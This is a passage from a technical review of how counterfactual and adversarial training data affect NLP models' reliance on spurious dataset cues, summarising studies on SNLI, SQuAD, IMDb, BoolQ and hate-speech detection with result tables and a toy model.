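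The pattern comes from the way Naik and colleagues generated the pairs. To make an entailment, they changed a number in the premise and put "less than" or "more than" in front of it. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750 pounds. To make a neutral pair, they swapped the two sentences, since having less than 750 pounds leaves open whether he has 350. To make a contradiction, they changed a number half the time and added a phrase to the original number the other half. As a result, the position of the phrase almost determines whether a pair is neutral.

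The two papers disagree about that position. Naik and colleagues' rules put the phrase in the premise of a neutral pair, but Liu and colleagues count it in the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues' counts fit the rules well if premise and hypothesis are swapped, so someone probably reversed the order in either the text or the data files, but the cue exists either way.

In ordinary pairs, the phrase can appear with any label. For example, "The trip took two hours" entails "The trip took more than an hour", but a model that had learned the second rule would label this pair neutral. That rule can't explain a large loss in accuracy by itself, because Naik and colleagues report that most MultiNLI development pairs don't involve quantities. The first rule could lower accuracy far more. Nearly all MultiNLI pairs lack both phrases, so a model that always followed this rule would answer "contradiction"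 almost every time and get about a third of the pairs right. Liu and colleagues don't break down the MultiNLI errors by label, so we can't tell whether their models had begun to answer "contradiction" too often.

### The last sentence

In the misleading SQuAD passages, the suspected cue is the position of the added sentence. On ordinary passages, a model that never answers from the last sentence would miss every question whose answer is there.

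Jia and Liang were the first to see signs of this. They trained BiDAF from scratch on SQuAD together with copies of its training passages that had a misleading sentence added. F1 on test passages altered the same way rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, while F1 on ordinary passages fell from 75.8% to 75.1%. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the test passages and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On these passages, the retrained model's F1 was 39.2%, compared with 34.3% for a model trained only on the original data. Almost all of the improvement had disappeared, but Jia and Liang made both changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered more.

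In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the two using a stronger version of BiDAF. Altered passages made up 20% of the training data. In one training set, the added sentence was always last. In the other, its position was random and the fake answers varied. The table gives F1 for each model.

| Training data | Ordinary passages | Sentence last | Sentence first | Sentence first, new fake answers |
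|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| With sentence always last | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| With random position and varied answers | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

For the model trained with the sentence always last, moving the sentence to the front lowered the score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. Position was clearly the main cue. Placing the sentence at random removed that cue, and the model then did about equally well wherever the sentence appeared.

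Removing the cue did not eliminate the small loss on ordinary passages, which was 0.9 points with the cue and 1.2 without it. Ignoring the last sentence therefore probably did not cause that loss. When Wang and Bansal also marked synonyms and antonyms in the input, the loss shrank to 0.1 points. They conclude that the model had previously been unable to recognise the altered words. However, all these models kept training on SQuAD, so the cue may still explain much of the larger loss when BiDAF trained further on misleading passages alone.

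SQuAD has its own cue, which misleads models on these passages. Wang and Bansal observe that most answers are in a sentence with a structure similar to the question's, so a model can do well by matching the two. There is good evidence that models do this. In 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang examined, the model's answer came from the added sentence, which closely resembles the question. The question and the original passage also shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the cases where BiDAF succeeded despite the added sentence, compared with 21.0% of those where it failed. A fall in SQuAD accuracy could therefore mean that a model has stopped matching wording, which helped it on SQuAD, or that it has started to avoid the end of the passage.

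### One hypothesis, three labels

The counterfactual SNLI pairs show how new data can cancel a cue that nobody has identified. For each original pair, Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise the premise in two ways, once for each of the other labels, and then revise the hypothesis in two ways, so each pair became five. The researchers trained a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, on the hypotheses alone.

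| Training pairs, hypotheses only | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with revised premises |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 original | 69.0 | 15.4 |
| 8,300 original | 60.2 | 20.5 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 44.0 | 25.8 |
| 6,600 revised only | 32.4 | 35.1 |

Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on either test. The 15.4% in the first row is far lower because the revised-premise test includes each original hypothesis twice, once with each of the two labels it did not have before. If the model guesses the original label, it is wrong both times, and if it guesses another label, it is right once. A model that is right on 69.0% of the original pairs should therefore score about (100 − 69.0)/2 = 15.5%.

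The same hypothesis occurs once with each label across the original pair and its two revised-premise versions. A model that ignores the premise gives the same answer all three times and is right once. In training, each word in the hypothesis appears equally often with each label, so P(label | word) is 1/3 within the three pairs.

The cancellation is incomplete, because the mixed set still gave 44.0%. Kaushik and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage mainly to the original data, since it disappears when the model trains only on revised pairs. But the original hypotheses are balanced in the mixed set, so the model must have learned mostly from the revised hypotheses, each of which occurs with just one label. Without the original pairs, the model learns from the revised premises that an original hypothesis never has its original label, which would offset the cues in the revised hypotheses.

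At equal training size, training on the mixed data lowered the hypothesis-only model's accuracy on the original pairs by 16 points, but lowered the accuracy of BERT, which saw both sentences, by only about four. BERT evidently did not need most of what the cues could have contributed.

### Cues inside counterfactual data

The habits of people who edit sentences can also strengthen cues. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that two well-known cues were stronger in the same collection of edited SNLI pairs than in the original pairs. Contradictions made up a larger share of the pairs whose hypothesis had a negation word, and entailments made up a larger share of the pairs whose premise contained over 90% of the hypothesis's words. Inserting "not" is a quick way to make a true sentence false, and an editor who changes as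 little as possible leaves most of the shared words in place.

The stronger negation cue seems to have affected the models. Joshi and He compared models trained on counterfactual data with models trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. On the negation stress test, the models trained on counterfactual data scored 49.6% and the others scored 57.5%. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively. The comparison was not possible for word overlap because both kinds of model got less than 10% of the non-entailments in HANS right.

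This is consistent with the fall in hypothesis-only accuracy. A skew confined to hypotheses with a negation word would barely affect the average over all hypotheses, and a hypothesis-only model can't use word overlap because its input doesn't include the premise.

Gardner and colleagues suggest that edits can avoid producing new cues if they change the label about half the time. The edited examples then have no single-word cues, under strong assumptions about the independence of edits that they concede are unrealistic for human editors. They checked this on edited versions of two datasets. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the label had changed 43% of the time for the median word, and nearly all the word cues disappeared. The edits to IMDb reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many word cues as the originals.

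Revised reviews cancel a word's link with sentiment only if the originals stay in the training set. Suppose "romantic" occurs in 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. If the editors flip each review's sentiment but leave that word in place, it then occurs in 20 positive reviews and 80 negative ones, so a model trained only on the revised reviews learns to associate it with negative sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues found that linear classifiers gave large weights to words such as "romantic" and "horror" when trained on either set alone, but that these words stopped predicting sentiment in the combined set. Further training on revised reviews alone could therefore lower accuracy on the original data by teaching the model to reverse a cue rather than ignore it.

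A model trained on the combined set might still use its old cues if it can recognise which examples are revised and treat them differently. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether this was feasible by training classifiers to distinguish original examples from revised ones. BERT classified 77.3% of the film reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On the inference pairs, it scored 64.8% with revised premises and 69.7% with revised hypotheses, where always answering "revised" would give 66.7%. So the strategy is possible for many reviews but hardly possible for the inference pairs. A sentiment model that does well on both test sets may still be using the old cues on reviews that look original, though the experiment doesn't show that any sentiment model does this.

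### Which cues count as spurious

These audits find correlations, but researchers disagree about which ones a model should stop using. Under the causal definition of Kaushik and colleagues, a film's genre is a spurious cue for sentiment but the word "amazing" is not. Gardner and colleagues object to both cues. They use the term "competency problems" for tasks in which no single word should predict the label. They accept that a system built to classify film reviews accurately should use "amazing", but they argue that if the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, the word is a distraction and the data should not reward its use. On this view, the same fall in accuracy could matter to a company that sorts reviews but not to a researcher who studies understanding.

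In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing words against labels can't achieve this aim. They give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can still memorise the pairs of words, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, then longer combinations.

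Balancing a dataset too thoroughly removes the task itself. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it. If we also balance the pairs, every pair must occur equally often with both labels, and nothing is left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether partial balancing would remove the spurious cues and keep the task. Their argument is strong against balancing everything but much weaker against balancing one cue that an audit has found, and they agree that removing some cues can improve generalization.

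Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. People rely on default assumptions when the context doesn't settle a question, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model that never learned such defaults would be worse at understanding ordinary language, even though each default is sometimes wrong. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn. Otherwise, they would rather train models on more varied contexts, including negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer when uncertain. They tested RoBERTa-large as a sentiment model on a sentence that said only that a film had, to the writer's "great surprise", turned out different from expected. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" or "surprise". They acknowledge that this is a single example.

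Eisenstein reached a similar conclusion at the same time by working out what meeting Gardner and colleagues' standard would require. The example is a simple grammar for restaurant reviews, each with a plain or negated verb and a favourable or unfavourable adjective. For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the sentiment, half of the favourable reviews would have to take the form "the pizza wasn't disappointing", and half of the unfavourable ones the form "the pizza wasn't delicious". People don't write like this, so nearly every word in any realistic dataset will predict the label to some extent. Counting can therefore produce a list of candidates, but someone who knows the task has to decide which are spurious. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the label.

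Negation still doesn't fit, a problem that Joshi and colleagues address. They describe each feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if we replaced the feature in an example that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither. In film reviews, a director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency for contradiction. Given a premise about a sum that grows over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, and nobody could label the hypothesis if "not" were blanked out. But adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence doesn't usually create a contradiction.

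Joshi and colleagues call both the director's name and "not" spurious, because neither is sufficient to determine the label, but they want a model to ignore only the name and to keep using "not" together with the rest of the sentence. If challenge examples teach a model to ignore directors' names, the only correct answers it loses on the original data are ones it had no good reason to give. Teaching it to ignore "not" also loses answers that it had reached by reading the sentence correctly. Joshi and colleagues found that removing necessary features like "not" from a model's internal representation hurt its performance significantly.

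## Matched comparisons of ordinary, counterfactual and adversarial training data

Only a training experiment can show how much a model's accuracy depends on a cue that an audit finds in the data. Researchers can train one model on ordinary examples and another on examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label, then compare their accuracy on the original test set. The two training sets should be the same size, because extra examples of almost any kind tend to raise accuracy, as the added reviews did for BERT in the study by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton.

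A matched comparison also avoids some problems with inoculation. The ordinary examples in the mixture protect the model from forgetting and ensure that every label appears in the training data. And researchers don't have to decide how much to fine-tune an already trained model, a choice that probably affected the accuracy losses in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Training sets of the same size can still differ in variety. A set of 1,700 reviews and their 1,700 revisions contains half as many independent reviews as a set of 3,400 ordinary ones. A model trained on the mixed set may do worse simply because its training data is less varied, even if no cue in the ordinary reviews is spurious.

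### Revised film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton left out the longest fifth of IMDb's training reviews, chose 2,500 of the rest at random, and had two workers revise each one. Workers replaced adjectives or ratings, and some put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept one for each review, which gave 1,707 pairs for training. On average, the positions that the two workers changed in the same review overlapped by only about a quarter, so the edits don't identify a single set of words that determine the sentiment.

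The table gives accuracy on ordinary reviews for five kinds of classifier. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes use only word counts. The Bi-LSTM reads the words in order, and the ELMo model does the same with word representations from a network already trained on other text.

| Model | 1,700 ordinary | 1,700 ordinary and 1,700 revised | 3,400 ordinary | 19,000 ordinary | 19,000 ordinary and 1,700 revised |
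|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 88.5 | 90.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 |

With 3,400 reviews in each set, BERT scored 1.7 points lower when trained on the mixed set than when trained on ordinary reviews, and the SVM scored 1.4 points lower. The other three models scored 1.1 to 3.7 points higher. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that breaking a model's reliance on spurious associations may lower accuracy, but that the loss may not be substantial. They don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

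Naive Bayes gained more accuracy from the mixed set than any other model, even though models that only count words should have lost the most accuracy if the set did its harm by cancelling cues that work on IMDb. One possible reason is that the revisions also cancel chance associations between words and labels, which are common in a small sample. This can't be the whole explanation, since the SVM uses the same word counts and lost accuracy.

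Adding the revised reviews to 19,000 ordinary ones did not lower any model's accuracy. BERT's accuracy stayed at 93.2% on ordinary reviews and rose from 88.3% to 93.9% on revised ones. The revised reviews made up only about 8% of the combined training set, so BERT could still learn what it needed from the ordinary ones.

Kaushik and colleagues also tried to measure how useful the unedited text was by itself. They deleted the edited passages from the ordinary training reviews, trained the classifiers on what remained, and tested them on complete reviews. The remaining text is compatible with either label, but the SVM still scored 57.8%, naive Bayes 59.1% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 49.2%, so it seems to have learned little of use from the unedited text alone, although a model trained without the main sentiment words may behave differently from one trained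 with them.

The evidence that BERT gave up cues specific to film reviews comes mainly from other datasets. With 3,400 training reviews each, the mixed set gave BERT higher accuracy than ordinary reviews did on Amazon product reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp business reviews (89.4% against 85.3%). We would expect a small loss on films and larger gains elsewhere if the model had stopped using cues that work only for films. But a model can gain elsewhere without losing accuracy on films, as Naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM did when they improved on IMDb and all three other datasets.

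### Revised premises and revised hypotheses

BERT lost more accuracy on natural language inference. It scored 77.8% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 73.5% after training on the mixed set of the same size. The table also gives BERT's accuracy on pairs in which a worker had revised either the premise or the hypothesis.

| Training pairs | Ordinary SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
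|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 ordinary | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 6,600 revised, both kinds | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| 8,300 ordinary and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |

Training on revised premises alone gave 50.6% accuracy on SNLI, but training on revised hypotheses alone gave 71.9%, almost as high as training on the ordinary pairs. The likely reason is that only the revised premises break the link between a hypothesis's wording and its label. In one ordinary pair, the premise describes an older man with glasses, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" is a contradiction. Revising the premise keeps that hypothesis but changes its label. A worker who revises the hypothesis instead writes a new one, such as "The man wears bifocals" for neutral. SNLI's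 original writers did much the same job and probably had similar habits, so cues a model learns from the new hypotheses can also work on SNLI.

A worker who revises the premise keeps the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" and changes the scene so that the hypothesis is entailed or neutral. As with the hypothesis-only model, training on such pairs without the originals can teach BERT to avoid the label that the hypothesis's wording suggests, which lowers accuracy on SNLI more than ignoring the wording would. The fall from 72.2% to 50.6% therefore overstates how much of BERT's accuracy came from cues in the wording.

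The revised premises may explain part of the fall in accuracy. SNLI's premises are photo captions, but some revised premises contain facts that a caption would be unlikely to mention, such as a bicycle "competition for people above 7 ft". The pairs with revised hypotheses keep the original captions. Kaushik and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of these odd premises from the effect of breaking the link between hypotheses and labels.

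In the matched comparison, BERT lost 4.3 points on SNLI but gained 20 on revised premises and 3.5 on revised hypotheses. The gain on revised premises is good evidence that BERT relied more on comparing the two sentences, because a model that sees only the hypothesis can't do well on those pairs. But the training set contained pairs made in the same way, so these results don't show whether the improvement carries over to other data.

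### Whether the price buys better generalization

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this on MultiNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the same mixed set of 8,300 pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 ordinary pairs that the workers had revised. Median accuracy was no better with the mixed set than with the same number of ordinary pairs. Both larger sets gave better results than the 1,700 pairs alone, so adding the revised pairs to those 1,700 did help.

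Huang and colleagues did not report accuracy on SNLI. If RoBERTa lost about as much accuracy there as BERT did, it did so without improving on MultiNLI. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the model only stopped using cues specific to SNLI, because it should then have done better on other data. However, MultiNLI has some of the same annotation artifacts, including the link between negation and contradiction, so a model that stopped using them could lose accuracy there too.

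Huang and colleagues also found that the mixed training set had less varied text than the ordinary set of the same size, a difference unrelated to spurious cues. The mixed set contained 4,800 distinct words and 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 6,200 and 60,200 in the ordinary set, because editors who change as little as possible repeat most of the text. The lower variety could account for some of BERT's shortfall on SNLI, and it may have offset a real benefit on MultiNLI.

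Models trained on the mixed set were less accurate on the negation stress test than models trained on only the 1,700 ordinary pairs in that set. Huang and colleagues suspected that the cause was a stronger link between negation and contradiction in the revised pairs, and Joshi and He later found this link.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, asked whether edited examples are worth their cost. They started with yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. Workers added or removed up to four words in a question to reverse its answer, and were encouraged to create questions that a RoBERTa model would answer with low confidence. Other workers then checked the answers. This process turned about 4,000 original questions into a dataset of 17,000.

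Suppose a new question costs 1 unit, an edited one costs r, and each original question comes with c − 1 edited versions. A budget b then pays for C original questions, where

b = C × (1 + (c − 1) × r)

Khashabi and colleagues paid 20 cents for an edited question and estimated that a new one would cost 60 cents, so an edit costs about a third as much. At that ratio, the money needed to write 1,500 questions from scratch would instead buy 750 original questions and three edits of each, for a total of 3,000.

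At this price, RoBERTa-large trained with edited questions did about 10% better on questions edited by experts, and about 5% better on yes-or-no questions from MultiRC, another reading dataset, than when it trained only on new questions. It also kept its accuracy on BoolQ's original test. When edited and new questions cost the same, the dataset was the same size either way, and the share of edited questions made no difference on two of the three test sets. The advantage of edited questions thus came from their lower price. This saving may not apply elsewhere, since Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit an inference example as to write one, which would put r close to 1.

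### Editors who change only one kind of thing

Minimal edits teach a model to attend to the words the editor changed, which is a problem if other words matter too. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a lady and her two children eating a pizza. An editor changes "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "drinking something", and the label changes from entailment to contradiction. Because "two" occurs once with each label in this pair, it seems not to help predict the label. But changing "two" to "three" would also have made the label contradiction. Minimal edits thus cancel the correlation between the label and the words that editors leave alone, whether or not those words are spurious cues.

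To test whether real data have this effect, Joshi and He sorted the revised SNLI pairs by type of edit. A "lexical" edit swaps a few words for others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" for "running". An "insert" edit only adds words, and a "resemantic" edit replaces a short phrase. They trained RoBERTa on 700 ordinary pairs and 700 revised pairs of one type, and compared the result with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each column below is a test set made from one type of edit.

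| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points but lowered it on lexical edits from 75.2% to 67.8%, and on negation edits by 14 points. Every test set consists of edited data, so these results don't measure accuracy on the original data. They show that training on edits can make a model worse at using words that determine the label. Joshi and He also derive this effect in a simple linear model. If it also occurs on SNLI's own test set, some of the accuracy lost there had come from legitimate cues.

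The damage was smaller and less regular on BoolQ, where Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 training questions with edited ones. Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on all five types of edit they tested. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation but lowered it on lexical edits, from 65.8% to 63.2%. The other 93% of the training set was ordinary, which may have kept the model from specializing too narrowly.

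Joshi and He also found that including more types of edit, with the total fixed at 1,400 examples, raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from MultiNLI. But the edits were less useful with stronger pre-training. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on counterfactual data and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8% respectively. Ordinary SNLI pairs apparently gave RoBERTa most of the benefit of the edits, plus some that the edits lacked.

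### Sexism and hate speech

The clearest cases in which performance falls on the original data but improves elsewhere come from abusive language detection. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, compared ordinary and counterfactual training data for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. In one counterfactual example, a sexist statement that females should not commentate on sport was edited into a non-sexist statement about AI. They kept the training set the same size and replaced half of it with edited examples for sentiment and hate speech. For sexism they replaced only a quarter, because edited examples existed only for the non-sexist label.

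The scores below are macro F1, which here is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, calculated over examples rather than words. The original test sets contain no edited examples. Logistic regression is a simple classifier based on word counts.

| Task and model | Original test, ordinary training | Original test, counterfactual training | Other dataset, ordinary training | Other dataset, counterfactual training |
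|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

All six models did worse on the original test and better on the other dataset. The most striking result was for hate speech, where a logistic regression model that only counts words scored 0.92 on the original data and 0.49 on tweets from another collection. Replacing half of its training data lowered its score on the original data by 0.20 and raised its score on the tweets by 0.08. Much of the 0.92 must have come from word cues that hold only in the original dataset.

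Sen and colleagues examined the most heavily weighted words in the logistic regression models. Models trained on ordinary data gave heavy weight to "script" for sentiment, "football" for sexism and "wrong" for hate speech. Counterfactual training shifted weight towards emotional words, gendered words and terms for social groups, which Sen and colleagues consider the core features of the three tasks.

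That classification is open to question. A sentence can contain a gendered word without being sexist, and someone who reports having been the target of a slur may repeat it. If editors usually remove hate by replacing the name of a group with something harmless, such as "my brother", a model can learn that naming the group makes a sentence hateful. The group's name would then be a spurious cue, as this report defines the term, and the edits would have strengthened it. Sen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that such a model will flag harmless posts that mention these groups. Cues of this kind may also have contributed to the gains on other datasets.

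### Questions written to fool a model

Examples written to fool a model may differ from the original data because the writers and instructions are new, because the writers are trying to make them hard, or because the researchers keep only the examples that fool the model. A randomized study by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues separated these causes. Workers wrote five questions about each passage, which was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model present. Every worker earned 75 cents per passage, and those in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

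The researchers built three datasets, each with 11,300 training questions. If three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, they put those three in the first dataset, three chosen at random from those written to fool BERT in the second, and three ordinary questions in the third. The original data came from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google. The table gives F1 on its held-out questions.

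| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,300 original | 74.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 |
| 11,300 new, no model present | 62.3 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| 11,300 new, attempts to fool BERT | 60.6 | 64.9 | 67.5 |
| 11,300 new, successful attempts only | 47.9 | 55.1 | 56.6 |
| 23,100 original | 80.5 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| 23,100 original and 11,300 with no model present | 79.8 | 80.4 | 81.2 |
| 23,100 original and 11,300 attempts | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
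| 23,100 original and 11,300 successful attempts | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

Adversarial writing explains only part of BERT's drop from 74.2 to 47.9. BERT lost 11.9 points when it trained on the third group's new questions, which weren't meant to be difficult. People who write questions while looking at a passage ask different things from people who search for information they don't have. When workers tried to fool the model, BERT's score fell by only another 1.7 points, and RoBERTa's was 2.1 points higher. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model then lowered each model's score by between 10 and 13 points.

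Selection changed the mix of questions. In held-out samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the attempts and 50 of the successes. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so few questions about dates counted as successes. A model trained on the successes therefore sees few of these questions, even though they are reasonable ones. Selection may also raise the share of wrongly marked answers, because a question with one will usually count as a success. The researchers had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, which would have removed some of these errors.

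When the models also trained on the original questions, the losses shrank to 0.9 points or less. Adding ordinary new questions lowered BERT's score by exactly as much as adding the successful attempts. Kaushik and colleagues describe the scores on the original data as generally comparable across models, but that is true only of the models in the bottom half of the table.

On other researchers' datasets, the benefit of training on adversarial questions depended on how the data had been collected. RoBERTa scored 7 to 10 points of F1 higher on Bartolo and colleagues' three adversarial test sets when trained on questions that had fooled a model than when trained on ordinary new questions. On nine of twelve other question-answering datasets, BERT did significantly better when trained on the ordinary new questions than on the questions written against BERT, and on six the advantage was more than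 10 points of exact match. DROP, whose writers had also worked against a model, was an exception. These results suggest that the models had learned to handle adversarial questions in particular, rather than improving at reading comprehension in general.

Other studies collected adversarial data in several rounds, retraining the model between them. According to Kaushik and colleagues, *Adversarial NLI* (2019) did this for three rounds of natural language inference and found that accuracy on the original test data rose when the model trained on a mixture of original and adversarial examples. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) used many more rounds on a small set of passages. It compared hypotheses written with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model that changed between rounds, testing each on new hypotheses about the same passages. This design suits testing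 whether adversarial writing eventually covers a task better. However, the test hypotheses come from the same project, so high scores on them may not carry over to an older dataset such as SNLI.

### Adding examples or replacing them

The choice of baseline explains much of the apparent disagreement between these studies. The BERT results of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton allow a rough estimate of what a revised example is worth compared with an ordinary one:

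relative value = (mixed set − original examples alone) / (larger ordinary set − original examples alone)

For the film reviews, this ratio is (88.5 − 87.4) / (90.2 − 87.4), or about 0.4. For SNLI, it is (73.5 − 72.2) / (77.8 − 72.2), or about 0.2. If the ratio is between 0 and 1, accuracy on the original data rises when researchers add the revised examples and falls when they replace ordinary examples with them. Only a negative ratio would mean that adding the revised examples lowered original accuracy. Sen and colleagues replaced ordinary examples and found that original accuracy fell. Two studies from 2026 added edited examples and found mostly gains on the original data, with exceptions that suggest the quality of the edits matters.

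In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026) edited reviews that can be positive about one thing and negative about another, such as a laptop's excellent battery and dull screen. A good edit reverses one opinion and leaves the other unchanged. The researchers generated edits automatically by several methods and added each method's edits to the same original training data.

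| Training data | Original accuracy | Accuracy on counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| With words swapped for opposites | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| With edits to a graph of the sentence's meaning | 86.9 | 65.3 |
| With rewrites by a prompted model | 87.6 | 68.7 |
| With rewrites that passed a series of checks | 88.4 | 74.6 |

Swapping words can turn "nice and smooth" into "poor and smooth", which contradicts itself. The two methods most prone to such errors slightly lowered accuracy on the original data, while the method with the most thorough checks raised it by 1.2 points. Rafiuddin and colleagues attribute the small losses to noisy or unnatural edits. The most thoroughly checked method also had the largest share of its edits accepted, 68.9% compared with 41.8% for word swapping, so it may have supplied more examples as well as better ones. The comparison doesn't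 include a model trained on equally many new ordinary reviews, so even this method's edited reviews may have helped much less than ordinary ones would have.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three language models edit examples in six languages and used the results to train a multilingual version of BERT. One of their datasets was XNLI, which consists of MultiNLI-style pairs translated into other languages. The edits doubled the training set, and they tested the model on XNLI's ordinary test set.

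When the training data were entirely in English, the edits raised accuracy in English by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Accuracy in the other five languages fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5.1 points. Those drops fall outside this report's definition of lost original accuracy, because the model had no training examples in those languages. When the model trained on all six languages, the edits from every language model raised accuracy in English, Arabic, German and Spanish, and results in Hindi were mixed. Accuracy in Swahili fell by 1.3 to 3.8 points, which does meet the definition because the training data included Swahili.

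Poor edits are the likeliest cause. The language models sometimes returned a sentence unchanged or answered in the wrong language, and sometimes their edits failed to change the correct label. The training set would then contain examples with wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues removed the unchanged sentences and those in the wrong language, accuracy rose by 0.2 points in English and by more than 2 points in Hindi and Swahili. (The Hindi and Swahili figures seem to come from their other dataset, on classifying sentences by topic.)

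They also tested the models on human-written counterfactual pairs for SNLI. With English-only training, accuracy on the English pairs fell from 38% to between 26% and 34%, although accuracy on XNLI's English test had risen. The XNLI gain may therefore have come from more training data rather than from less reliance on spurious cues. The counterfactual test was probably very small, since every reported percentage is an even number, as it would be with 50 examples.

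## Simple models that show when a loss must occur

In most of these experiments, the challenge examples differed from the original data in several ways at once. They broke the link between a cue and the label, but many also had odd wording, wrong labels, a missing label or less varied text. In a mathematical model, we can break only that link and work out how this affects accuracy on the original data.

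### A signal and a cue

The numbers in this example are invented. A model sees two features, a signal and a cue, each of which points to one of two equally common labels. The signal is right 80% of the time in every dataset. The cue is right 90% of the time in the original data but only 50% of the time in the challenge data. Given the true label, whether the signal is wrong is independent of whether the cue is wrong.

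| | Original data | Challenge data |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 40% |
| Only the cue right | 18% | 10% |
| Only the signal right | 8% | 40% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 10% |

When the cue and the signal agree, the best rule gives the answer they share, so the best rules for the two datasets can differ only when the features disagree. In the original data, the cue is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, so the best rule follows the cue. It scores 90% on the original data and 50% on the challenge data. In the challenge data, the signal is right in 40 of every 50 disagreements, so the best rule follows the signal and scores 80% on both datasets.

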